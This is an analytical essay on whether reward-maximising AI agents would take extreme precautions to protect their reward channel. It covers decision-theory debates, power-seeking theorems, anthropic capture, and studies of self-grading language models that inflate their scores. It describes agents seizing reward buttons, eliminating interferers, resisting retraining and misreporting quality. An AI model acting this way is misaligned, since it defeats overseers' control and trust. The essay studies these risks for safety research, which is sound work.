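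A reward-maximising agent may still build comet shields out of energy it has no other use for, since even a gain of 10⁻¹⁵ then justifies the work. The dispute over fanaticism is about how much to sacrifice for a tiny chance, so a philosopher who rejects fanaticism has no particular reason to object to a shield built from spare energy.

An upper limit on value can even make an agent focus on unlikely dangers. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was as good as the present, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. If value has an upper limit and the historians are right, the world is already so close to the limit that helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. So it can be better to help a few people in a way that works only if the conspiracy theory is true.

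An agent close to its maximum reward is in a similar position. Suppose its utility can't exceed 1, and the agent is almost certain that its channel is safe. If the channel is safe, its utility is already within 10⁻¹⁰ of the maximum. There is a one-in-a-million chance that something has gone wrong unnoticed, in which case its utility is 0.5 and a backup would add 0.1. Improving the likely case gains at most 10⁻¹⁰, whereas the backup gains 10⁻⁷ on average, a thousand times as much.

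Some philosophers and economists defend bounded utility as a principle of rationality, not just as a convenient design. Its main difficulty is that choices can then depend on things nobody can change. In Wilkinson's example, if events in ancient Egypt were good enough to bring the world close to the limit on utility, that could change which charity someone should support today.

The same thing can happen with an agent's past rewards. Suppose an agent's utility is R / (R + 1,000), where R is all the reward it has ever received. It can choose between 1,000 more units for certain and a 50% chance of 3,000. At the start, the sure gain has an expected utility of 0.5 and the gamble 0.375, so the agent takes the sure gain. After it has collected 9,000 units, the sure gain has an expected utility of about 0.909 and the gamble about 0.912, so it gambles. An engineer would want to know that the agent's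 willingness to take risks changes as its total grows, whether or not this is a good theory of rational choice.

Risk aversion, which some researchers propose as a training target, can also make an agent more protective. Beckstead and Thomas discuss a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which a separate function adjusts probabilities to reflect attitudes to risk. If the function squares the probability of success, a one-in-a-million chance of a prize counts as one in a trillion, which makes such gambles much less attractive. But it also squares a 999,999-in-a-million chance of keeping the reward channel, to about 999,998 in a million, so the agent would give up about twice as much to remove the remaining risk as it would without the adjustment.

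### Rounding down to zero

The most direct way to stop an agent from acting on tiny probabilities is to make it treat them as zero. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, recommends this however large the stakes. He argues that in some situations, people who maximise expected utility will very probably end up poor and near death for no good reason. The undiscounted agent is in this kind of situation, because it works for 2.3 million steps on its own protection and has a nine-in-ten chance of losing its channel before it finishes.

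The right threshold isn't obvious. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing a seatbelt isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff. The two cases differ in how much a person gives up, since fastening a seatbelt takes a second, so a threshold based only on probability can't distinguish between them.

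A more serious difficulty is that small risks add up. Suppose an agent ignores anything less likely than one in a billion, and faces a million separate threats, each with a 1 in 10 trillion chance of destroying its reward channel this year. It would ignore every one of them, even though the chance that at least one destroys the channel is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the threshold.

The result also depends on how the agent describes its situation. The chance that some asteroid hits the computer may be above the threshold even if the chance that a particular asteroid hits it on a particular day is below it. Pruss (2023) makes the same point with a prize chosen at random between one cent and 10 billion dollars. Each exact amount has a probability of one in a trillion, but the agent shouldn't ignore every possible prize for that reason.

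Beckstead and Thomas construct a better rule, which they call tail discounting. The agent ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and largely disregards those at the two extremes, up to a fixed total probability at each end. Dividing an asteroid strike into a million possible strikes makes no difference, because they all lead to the same bad outcome and the rule counts them together. With a threshold of one in a billion, the agent in the example would take the million threats seriously. If protection had a downside, the agent would reduce the threats only until the total chance of losing the channel was about one in a billion.

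The rule uses the extreme outcomes only to break ties, but an idle agent that already receives the maximum reward faces a tie. Building another shield from spare energy leaves all the likely outcomes exactly as good as before, so the extreme outcomes break the tie in favour of the shield. Monton's view has the same result if the agent also accepts that an option is better when it is never worse and sometimes better. Without a tie-breaker, the agent would be indifferent between building the shield and doing nothing, and might do either. Thresholds can therefore stop an agent from giving up reward to guard against remote threats, but they don't reliably stop it from using up resources it doesn't need.

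A commenter on *Probabilities small enough to ignore* suggested setting the threshold so low that someone who took every bet below it over a lifetime would expect to win less than one. An agent that runs for ten years and faces a million threats a year has 10 million chances of disaster, so its threshold is about 1 in 10 million and it can ignore threats of 1 in 10 trillion. An agent that faces threats at the same rate for a billion years has a quadrillion chances, so its threshold falls to 1 in a quadrillion and it has to take those same threats seriously. Under this rule, long-lived agents can ignore the fewest threats, and they are the agents most likely to take extreme precautions.

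Rounding small probabilities down to zero can also make an agent careless. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that someone who excludes improbable states will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one at the same odds. An agent that ignored anything below one in a million per step would do nothing to reduce a hazard of one in two million, so it would last only about two million steps on average. People who fear extreme precautions might welcome that, but they wouldn't want the same agent to run a nuclear power station, where it would ignore small risks of a serious accident.

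An agent that ignores probabilities below a threshold can also undo its own decisions. Suppose its threshold is one in a billion, and it has a shield against an asteroid that has a one-in-10-billion chance of striking. It ignores the asteroid and dismantles the shield for a little extra reward. But there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a telescope will later detect something that raises the probability of a strike to one in 10 million. If that happens, the agent has to rebuild the shield, giving up many times the reward it gained by dismantling it. The agent could have foreseen this, but its rule made it ignore the asteroid until the telescope report came in.

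### Penalising claims of vast influence

Another approach changes the probabilities and keeps the decision rule. Yudkowsky considered giving a lower probability to any hypothesis that requires an enormous amount of computation. That would deal with the mugger, but he worried that it would also favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation than real galaxies.

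The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different penalty in a comment on Yudkowsky's post (cited in the Wikipedia article *Pascal's mugging*). If one person could decide the fate of a billion others, at most about one person in a billion could be in that position, so someone who hears that they are in it should start by dividing the probability by a billion. The penalty grows in proportion to the number of victims the mugger claims, so the expected loss stays small. Yudkowsky later objected that the penalty could be too strong, because for a number like 3^^^^3, no evidence a human brain could take in would overcome it, even if the mugger tore open the sky and showed his powers.

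The penalty gives an agent little reason to dismiss the risk of an asteroid strike on its computer, because such a strike doesn't require the agent to have any special influence over others. The timing of the strike doesn't have to be special either, since losing the channel at any step would end the reward at every later step. Penalties of this kind make extravagant promises less credible, but unlikely threats to a reward channel are mostly ordinary physical events with modest consequences.

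### Operators outside the simulation

The strangest threat is that the agent may be in a simulation whose operators could cut off its reward at any time. No shield could prevent this, so the agent could protect its reward only by guessing what behaviour the operators would approve of and acting that way.

This possibility might make an agent *less* dangerous. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "anthropic capture" for the idea that an AI might assign a substantial probability to living in a simulation and adjust its behaviour to suit whoever might be running it. It might hold back from seizing power in case the operators were testing it. This would work even if nobody ran any simulations, as long as the AI thought that somebody might.

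Anthropic capture works best on an agent with little to gain by misbehaving, because even a small chance of being in a simulation can then deter it. Take the agent with 1,000 steps ahead of it, which earns 0.6 per step by honest work and could earn 1 per step if it tampered and had perfect protection. Suppose that in a simulation, the operators would end its reward as soon as it tampered. Honest work is worth 600 in either case, while tampering is worth 1,000 if the world is real and nothing if it is simulated. The agent will therefore work honestly if it thinks the chance of a simulation is more than 40%. If honest work earned 0.999 per step, a chance of more than one in a thousand would be enough.

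An obvious objection is that the operators might want the opposite, and switch off timid agents because they are looking for bold ones. Critics of Pascal's wager make a similar point when they imagine a god who admits only atheists to heaven. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post said that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause vast suffering in the world outside our simulation, but might just as well prevent it, so he saw no reason to avoid those letters.

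The two possibilities seem evenly matched for a random string of letters, but less so for an AI deciding whether to seize power. People have an obvious reason to test whether a powerful AI is safe before they release it, and it is harder to think of a reason to punish one for leaving its reward channel alone. An AI that knew people run such tests would have some evidence that operators who test for safety are more common than operators who would punish it for leaving the channel alone.

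The opposite hypotheses need to cancel exactly only when the agent has little else at stake. A one-in-a-billion difference in probability between the two kinds of operator wouldn't matter in practice to an agent that would gain 400 units by tampering, but it could decide what an idle agent already at its maximum does. Yudkowsky feared something similar, an AI whose actions depended on whatever tiny imbalance remained after most of the possibilities cancelled out. Such an agent might build a fortress, refuse to build one, or spend centuries on a pointless ritual, and nobody could predict which without knowing its exact probabilities.

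### Can the agent know the odds?

No real agent has exact probabilities. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a conversation in which a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility. The two then consider how far this would help him avoid future muggings.

For remote threats, allowing for error changes the agent's estimates enormously. Suppose the true benefits and harms of one kind of precaution are typically around one part in 10 billion, while the agent's estimates are typically wrong by one part in a million. The agent estimates that a particular shield will gain it one part in a million. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves centred on zero, it should shrink that estimate by a factor of about 100 million, to one part in 100 trillion. The shield would then justify almost no sacrifice.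 But the estimate is still above zero, so allowing for error doesn't by itself stop an agent that gives up nothing by taking the precaution.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that limited reasoners must be free to ignore very small probabilities, because no rule can reasonably demand perfect precision from them. Wilkinson replies that if an agent may ignore probabilities below some threshold, and no rule can demand precision, then it may also ignore those slightly above the threshold, and eventually all of them. He adds that a strict threshold requires more precision than expected value does, since the agent has to know whether each probability is above or below it.

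Smith's point is still somewhat plausible as a prediction about real machines. An agent can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting craters and tracking orbits, and it can test whether a shield works. It has no comparable record of simulation operators, and it can't check whether a ritual has pleased them. A bounded agent would therefore have better reason to act on a one-in-a-billion chance of an asteroid than on an equal chance of an operator. If it had spare energy, it might do best to build telescopes first.

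## Do theorems about power-seeking predict this much caution?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that agents with very different goals would protect themselves. Researchers have since tried to prove something similar while assuming almost nothing about what the agent wants. Their theorems show that many goals give an agent a reason to stay in operation, but to build a fortress around a camera, an agent must also be willing to devote many resources to reducing very small risks.

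### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known of these theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They assume that the agent's world has a finite number of states, that the agent knows exactly how likely each action is to lead to each state, and that it always acts optimally. They keep this world fixed and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

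A small example shows how the counting works. Suppose a robot must end up permanently in one of three states: off, working in room A, or working in room B. If it stays on, it can choose either room. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step to the three states. In two of them, being off has the reward of 3, so a robot that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future switches itself off. In the other four, one of the rooms has the reward of 3, so the robot stays on.

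The same thing happens with any three different numbers, so two thirds of the possible assignments favour staying on. With 999 rooms instead of two, the share would be 999 in 1,000. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They take any reward function and count how many of the ways of reassigning its rewards to the states favour each option. If an agent maximises average reward and could settle somewhere else, at least as many reassignments favour avoiding a particular permanent state, such as being off, as favour entering it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour keeping the player alive, although most of them don't resemble the game's real score.

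Another of their theorems holds for any discount factor and applies to two actions that lead to separate parts of the world. If the futures available after the first action include a relabelled copy of all the futures available after the second, the first is optimal for at least as many versions of the reward function as the second, so keeping options open tends to be optimal.

They define the power of a state s as the reward per step that an optimal agent could expect from then on, averaged over possible reward functions:

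power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward that state has. An agent that can move straight to either of two rooms and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such random numbers.

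By the same arithmetic, an agent with n rooms to choose from has a power of n/(n + 1), which levels off quickly. Going from 1,000 rooms to 2,000 raises power from about 0.9990 to 0.9995. If the agent chose between separate buildings with 1,000 and 2,000 rooms, the larger building would contain the best room two times out of three. But on average the larger building would raise the agent's reward by only about 0.0005 per step. Most agents would prefer more options, but a typical one wouldn't give up much reward to get them.

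An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal, either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a case with random rewards where one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3. The second action is optimal with probability 2/3, and the first with probability 1/3. Turner and colleagues explain that power depends on the average value of a position, and an action can raise that average even if it is a detour for most reward functions.

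### A vote doesn't set a price

A vote shows how many reward functions favour staying on, but not how strongly each of them does. The robot with two rooms might have either of these sets of rewards:

| Rewards assigned to off, A and B, in any order | Share of assignments that favour staying on | Most reward per step the robot would give up to stay on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 | two thirds | 0.02 |
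| 0, 0 and 1 | two thirds | 1 |

The vote is the same in both rows, but in the bottom row the robot might give up fifty times as much to stay on. So we can't tell from a theorem about votes whether a robot slightly prefers to stay on or would sacrifice almost everything to do so.

The theorems also apply poorly to unlikely threats. Suppose a shield would cut an agent's risk per step from one in a million to one in ten million. The shield changes the probabilities of the agent's futures, so the futures with it aren't relabelled copies of the futures without it, and the theorem about keeping options open doesn't apply. Most precautions against unlikely events change probabilities in this way. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in the environment can make their conditions hard to meet.

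The result about shutdown has a different problem. It applies to agents that can avoid shutdown completely, and no agent can be sure of avoiding every asteroid and cosmic ray. Suppose an agent has at least a one-in-a-billion chance per step of shutting down for good, whatever it does. Over an unlimited future, it is then certain to shut down eventually, and its long-run average reward equals the reward for being off, however long it lasts first. An agent that maximises this average gains nothing by cutting the risk per step from one in a million to one in a billion. It would value only a precaution that might remove the risk altogether.

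Turner and colleagues come closest to the fortress claim when they conjecture that, with a discount factor close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They don't prove this, and they say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. They also note that most real tasks involve hidden information and that even superhuman trained systems rarely act optimally, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over.

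### Desires drawn at random

Gallow uses decision theory to study an imagined superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. To represent our ignorance, he gives each way the world could turn out a random value, independent of the others. Sia is rational, so she chooses the option with the highest expected value.

If Sia makes a single choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the options are. For example, if she has to decide once whether to build a comet shield, there is a 50% chance that she will prefer to build it. This is because the set-up doesn't assume that Sia wants to avoid comets. She might want to be hit by one, or dislike shields.

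Sia's choices become biased when she has more options or more than one choice to make. If the values she places on outcomes are drawn at random from a bell curve, she is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. An option with many possible results averages many of these values, so its expected value is usually near the middle of the range. An option with one certain result is more often very good or very bad, so it is more often the best available. It is also more often the worst, but Sia can then choose something else.

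This bias seems to favour precautions, since a good shield makes the future more predictable, but the bias is weak. In Gallow's illustration with three options, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. If one option has a certain result and the other two are coin flips, the same method gives about 37% for the certain one and 32% for each coin flip.

For a very unlikely threat, the effect almost disappears. Suppose Sia can build a shield that cuts a risk from one in a million to one in ten million, or take one of two other actions that leave the risk unchanged. Assume that nothing else about the future is uncertain. Her chance of choosing the shield is about 8 in 100 million higher than one in three. Having further choices to make after surviving also favours the shield, but for a threat this unlikely that effect is about as small.

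Precautions can also leave *more* to chance. Gallow points out that keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may make the future less predictable than killing it would, and that the results of new technology are hard to foresee. Building a fortress that used all the energy on Earth would involve new technology and anger many people, so a preference for predictable plans could make an AI less likely to build one.

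Sia also has a bias towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. Each of the three possible results is equally likely to be the one she now values most, and two of them involve keeping her desires, so she keeps them with probability 2/3. This bias could give an agent a reason to resist retraining, which is a near and likely threat, but not a reason to put much effort into guarding against threats that hardly affect its chances of getting what it wants.

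Sia's bias towards having more choices later can even make her reckless. In one of Gallow's examples, she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing makes more later choices possible, even though it might kill her. Sia is therefore more likely to play than to take the safe option, other things being equal.

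Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. Some people have suggested to him that a superintelligence would gather resources because doing so would cost it very little. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs already assumes something about the agent's desires. This is a good reply about Sia, but a reward maximiser counts only lost reward as a cost, so building a shield costs it nothing if it loses no reward by doing so.

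### How far an agent would go

A theorem that agents pursue something doesn't establish that they pursue it to extremes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes this its main criticism of the argument that AI systems will seek power over humanity. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that predicting a catastrophe requires showing that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently and would accept the consequences.

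Extreme precautions raise the same problem of degree. An agent might look after its reward channel as most people look after their health, without devoting all its spare resources to it. But a strict reward maximiser doesn't care about fairness or the law unless they affect its reward, so it lacks Thorstad's reason for leaving the bank alone. The limits on its precautions are the reward it would lose by taking them and any new dangers they would create.

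Thorstad also challenges the counting in the work of Turner and colleagues. He replaces the single state in which the agent is switched off with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In each one, it might count a different sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same counting most reward functions favour going there.

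One could accept this and keep agents harmless by offering them a Dreamland. Or one could say that a sensible agent would value all these states about equally, because counting one sheep is much like counting another. If so, we can't predict much about what an agent will do from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown is much weaker. The theorem is still correct, but its prediction depends on how we divide the world into states, much as a probability threshold depends on how we divide up the threats.

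He adds that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more versions that favour a crime. But the person is no more likely to commit a crime because these versions exist. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that some versions of a reward function may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good one. They reply that it may be hard to find a version that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

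*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of the criticism, includes what Thorstad calls the wise fool problem. In many models, the agent is clever enough to defeat humanity, but its mind is described with simple tools from reinforcement learning that leave it unable to respond to reasons against doing so. This is a reason to doubt that an advanced system would be a strict reward maximiser, but it doesn't show that a strict reward maximiser would hold back. Such an agent could understand every moral objection and still act only for reward.

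### Choosing between ranges of outcomes

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) answers both philosophers and defends a limited version of the claim that agents tend to seek power. He considers agents that maximise expected utility and have any goals at all about how things finally turn out. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each.

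If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the extra lotteries widen the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually fits this pattern, because a living agent can often produce the same results as a dead one by doing nothing.

Having more information doesn't lower the reward an agent can expect, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. This supports Bostrom's picture of an agent that keeps recounting its paperclips, as long as recounting uses up nothing it needs.

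Tarsney also considers an agent that has to take a risk to gain power. It can accept a weak position for certain, or take a gamble that leads to a bad outcome with probability p and to a stronger position otherwise. If the stronger position widens the agent's range of lotteries in every direction, it takes the gamble as long as p is small enough.

How much risk an agent will accept to gain power depends on its utilities. Suppose the bad outcome is worth 0, the weak position 0.8 and the stronger one 0.81. The agent will accept up to about a 1.2% chance of the bad outcome to reach the stronger position. If the stronger position is worth only 0.800001, it will accept at most about one chance in 800,000. Both agents would accept some risk for power, as the theorem predicts, but the first would accept nearly 10,000 times as much.

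Without knowing more about an agent's goals, we can't always tell which of two positions it would prefer. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with random goals are likely to choose. His proof compares two positions that give the agent different kinds of control. With four possible outcomes, for example, one position might let the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other might let it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving the other three at a sixth each.

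An easy-to-please agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, gets an expected utility of 1 by ruling out the bad outcome and 5/6 by making a good one more likely. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0, gets 1/3 by ruling out a bad outcome and 1/2 by making the good one more likely. Easy-to-please agents therefore do better by guarding against the worst cases.

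An agent that has seized its reward channel is easy to please in this sense if its reward is capped, because nearly any outcome gives it the maximum reward as long as it keeps the channel. It would care more about protecting the channel than about being able to bring about a particular state of the world. Tarsney's distinction helps explain why such an agent would spend its power on defence, but we have to know the agent's goal to apply the distinction.

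He thinks his results are most useful for predicting how agents behave when they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. The results predict much less in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. He also points out that one agent can have power without reducing another's, though a fortress that took people's energy clearly would reduce theirs.

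Tarsney makes almost no quantitative claims. He says the most interesting thing to calculate would be how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would be very bad for it. He leaves that calculation to future research because it requires assumptions about where the agent's goals come from and what it would risk. Thorstad's 2026 paper doesn't take up this analysis but is compatible with it. An agent can prefer power without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it.

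### When the goal is known

The theorems are designed for agents whose goals are unknown, but we know the goal of a strict reward maximiser. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 per step while its channel works and 0 once the channel fails. In the robot example, being off is then worth 0 and at least one of the rooms is worth 1. The agent therefore prefers to stay on, and we don't need to count the other ways of assigning the rewards to show this.

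This makes the case for protection much stronger than for an agent with random goals. Sia has an even chance of preferring the comet shield, but the reward maximiser is certain to prefer it if the shield lowers the hazard and gives up no reward. The reward maximiser would also lose all its future reward if it lost the channel, whereas an agent with random goals may find being off almost as good as being on. Ring and Orseau's result about survival also depends on knowing what the agent maximises.

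Even then, the reward numbers matter. The agent whose button only brings relief, for example, has no reason to prefer survival to being off. A theorem about most reward functions allows for exceptions like this, and a designer could choose one deliberately.

However, knowing the agent's goal isn't enough to work out how much it would spend. That depends heavily on its patience, as the earlier arithmetic showed, which the theorems don't specify.

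## Do systems trained with reward become agents of this kind?

Engineers usually train a neural network with reward rather than programming it to maximise reward, so what the finished network aims at depends on how training changed it. Alex Turner, who led the work on power-seeking theorems, argues that it probably won't aim at reward. If he is right, nobody is likely to build the kind of agent that would take extreme precautions to protect its reward signal. Other researchers think that getting a reward button pressed can be one of the easiest goals for an agent to learn. Experiments on trained systems have started to test parts of this dispute, but they are far from testing whether a system would take such extreme precautions.

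### The robot that leaves the button alone

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) counts a system as a reward-seeker only if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing its task to doing its task without getting reward. Turner doubts that training will produce many such systems, because when reward arrives, the training algorithm identifies which recent computations led to it and makes them more likely in similar situations.

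Turner compares this to eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". The reward would strengthen thoughts about reward only if the person had been having them, for instance if they chose pizza to stimulate their own reward circuitry.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so the training strengthens computations like "if there is rubbish ahead, pick it up". Later, the robot learns that pressing the button changes its network. It could press the button itself, but that would train it to press buttons, and it would then put away less rubbish. Since it cares about putting away rubbish, it leaves the button alone. The blue-painting robot refused to hold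 a screen to its camera for much the same reason.

Turner argues that although training selects networks that get a lot of reward, it needn't eventually select one that aims at reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then networks that seek reward, the goal or red objects all do equally well. He adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their aim in life.

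Textbooks also contain proofs that certain learning algorithms end up with the best possible strategy for getting reward, but these proofs assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive, since an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Turner points out that under the conditions of these proofs, an algorithm could force someone to become a drug addict, and would eventually send them to another continent if the most rewarding drug were there. He accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, but he doesn't think real training produces anything like AIXI.

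He does not rule out reward-seeking. If the robot bumped into the button early in training, the reward would strengthen the habit of pressing it, so he advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands what the button does. He also expects trained agents to care about reward to some extent, as some people do, but less than they care about other things. In a note added in 2023, he limited the argument to methods that adjust a network's behaviour directly, without giving it a model of the world to plan with.

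Turner also said that he hadn't analysed what happens when a language model is trained with reinforcement learning after learning to predict text. This is now a serious gap, because most of the systems people worry about are trained that way. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and cheating AI systems before its first reward. It may therefore already have thoughts about reward, which training can strengthen whenever they lead to a higher score.

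The rubbish robot might want control of the button even if it has no interest in reward. In a footnote to Turner's essay, Quintin Pope remarks that an AI would probably want such control to stop anyone from changing its values. But the robot could do this by smashing the button, which a reward maximiser would never do. The robot would still have a reason to protect itself from an asteroid, because it can't put away rubbish once it has been destroyed, but it wouldn't mind if the asteroid hit the button.

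### The agent that wants the button pressed

A plan known as reward button alignment is based on the opposite expectation. The designers connect an agent's reward to a large red button on the wall and press it a few times. Because each press is easy to notice and comes immediately before the reward, the learning algorithm easily links the two. The agent comes to want the button pressed, much as an animal wants another dose of an addictive drug. People can then get useful work from it by promising to press the button if it designs a better solar cell, for example.

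The person who described this plan considers it terrible, because an agent that became capable enough would seize the button and get rid of anyone who might interfere. The plan is relevant here because it gives a definite reason to expect a trained agent to care about part of its reward channel.

The agent might at first want something slightly different, such as for any red button to be pressed. If it keeps learning, it will press other red buttons, get no reward and lose interest in them. A critic objected that people addicted to drugs often wish they weren't, so a very capable agent might try to remove its desire for the button. The reply was that addicts have many other drives that compete with their craving, whereas the designers of this agent would have turned off its other sources of reward.

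Turner's robot and the button agent behave differently partly because they learn differently. Reward directly strengthens whatever the robot was doing. The button agent learns a model of the world and a separate estimate of how good each situation is, then plans to reach the situations with the highest estimates. Any situation that reliably comes just before reward, such as the button being pressed, gets a high estimate.

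It also matters whether an agent keeps learning. *two notions of a goal* points out that once an agent's training ends, it can act only on the goals it already has. If the rubbish robot's training ends before it finds the button, pressing the button later won't change what it wants. An agent that never stops learning could press the button once by accident and then want to press it again. But just understanding how the button works wouldn't make it want to press it, just as a pharmacologist can study cocaine for years without becoming addicted.

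The button agent is strictly a utility maximiser, because it wants an event in the world, the button press, and not a number in its memory. It has no reason to open the wall and join the wires, since the reward would then arrive without a button press. But it does have a reason to protect the wires. If a mouse chewed through them, pressing the button would stop bringing reward, and the agent would gradually lose interest in pressing it. An agent that foresaw this would expect fewer button presses in future, so it would guard most of the reward channel. Its patience would still affect how much it gave up to guard against an asteroid.

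Designers could avoid giving the agent such an obvious target. For example, they could pause it after it writes an email, have a person score the email, and deliver the reward without any visible sign. The agent might then find sending good emails satisfying in itself. But it might learn to write emails that merely look good to the person scoring them, or learn that misbehaviour is fine as long as nobody notices.

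### Cohen's reply

The hosts of Hear This Idea put Turner's objection to Cohen using the example of a dog breeder. The breeder breeds from the best-performing dog in each litter instead of giving the dogs treats. The dogs never find out that anyone is selecting them, so it would be odd to say they want to be selected.

Cohen replied that some agents have to learn their goal as they go along. The agent in his video-game example needs some indication of how well it is doing in each new game, such as the score on the screen. If it plays a wide range of games well, it must be treating the score as evidence about its goal, and it could interfere with what it sees. He made the same point about a chatbot whose user sometimes says "perfect, that's great". The chatbot might consider the possibility that its goal is just to have the microphone pick up those words.

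Cohen also doubted that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to. He thought part of the disagreement was only about words. Turner's supporters would say that a chess program just wants to win, while Cohen would say that it believes reward comes from winning. Either way, chess is the kind of narrow task he had already excluded with his third assumption.

Cohen thinks people are a poor guide to future AI systems because evolution is a slow and clumsy optimiser. It can test a change only by letting real people live with it, and it hasn't had time to adapt us to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world can simulate situations where the usual signs of success are misleading, and train an agent to handle them. He therefore expects better algorithms to discard agents that pursue anything other than reward.

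His reply is convincing for agents that learn their goal from a score they can see, but less so for a network that never sees its reward. The training algorithm can use the reward to adjust the network without showing it the number. Such a network could get its reward by trying very hard to put away rubbish. A reward-seeker would do better only when putting away rubbish wasn't the best way to get reward. How often that happens depends on the training. For instance, a careless grader gives a model many opportunities to score well without doing what the developers wanted.

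### What small agents learn to want

Brown and Young (2026, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*) studied how training shapes an agent's goals, using a setting simple enough to repeat the training hundreds of times. They trained small networks to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze on an 8 × 8 grid. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave −0.1. Some agents trained on a single goal, while others then trained on a second. Each stage lasted 3 million steps and used a method of the type Turner's argument covers.

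They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects 100 times each, including some colours and shapes the agent had never seen. The training didn't require the agents to have consistent preferences between these objects, but they mostly did. When Brown and Young gave every object a score based on some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted which object it would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

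The agents generally paid more attention to shape than to colour. Those trained on one goal and then another still valued features of the first, even when the second didn't share them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and learned to value the new feature less than they otherwise would have. Across 298 agents, a simple ten-variable model predicted these preferences fairly well from training history alone.

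This fits Turner's account, since the agents learned to pursue things that had accompanied reward, and early goals persisted. It also suggests that the order of training could matter for reward-seeking. A robot that learns to value clean floors before it knows anything about reward might go on valuing them, whereas a language model that thinks about graders from the start might develop differently. But the study couldn't test this, because its agents never saw their reward as a number, had no way to tamper with it, and were far too simple to understand their own training.

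### Models that mark their own work

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026), by contrast, the models had complete control over their reward. Africa and Ting trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarise news articles in one sentence. They used three versions of the training:

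- In the control version, an outside measure of quality set the reward.
- In the "honest" version, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on its reward.
- In the "self-grade" version, the model's own grade was its reward.

On summaries, the self-grading Llama model soon received a reward of about 0.95 out of 1, while the quality of its summaries was about 0.05. The control model reached about 0.20 on both. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation by subtracting a model's true score from the grade it gave itself. Inflation on summaries was about 0.92 when the grade determined the reward and 0.55 when it didn't, so the models were already very overconfident, and control over the reward added about 0.37. Inflation was much lower on film reviews, at about 0.20, perhaps because those answers are clearly right or wrong. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right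 while inflating its grades, so a model can inflate its grades and still do the task.

They also proved that an ideal reward maximiser would behave like this. Suppose one action always gives the maximum reward of 1, and honest work gives at most 0.6. Taking that action instead of working honestly gains at least 0.4 now and loses nothing later, so the agent takes it every time, whatever its discount factor. The proof relies on the action always being available. This means nobody can take the reward away, as with Ring and Orseau's immortal agents, so the agent has no reason to defend it.

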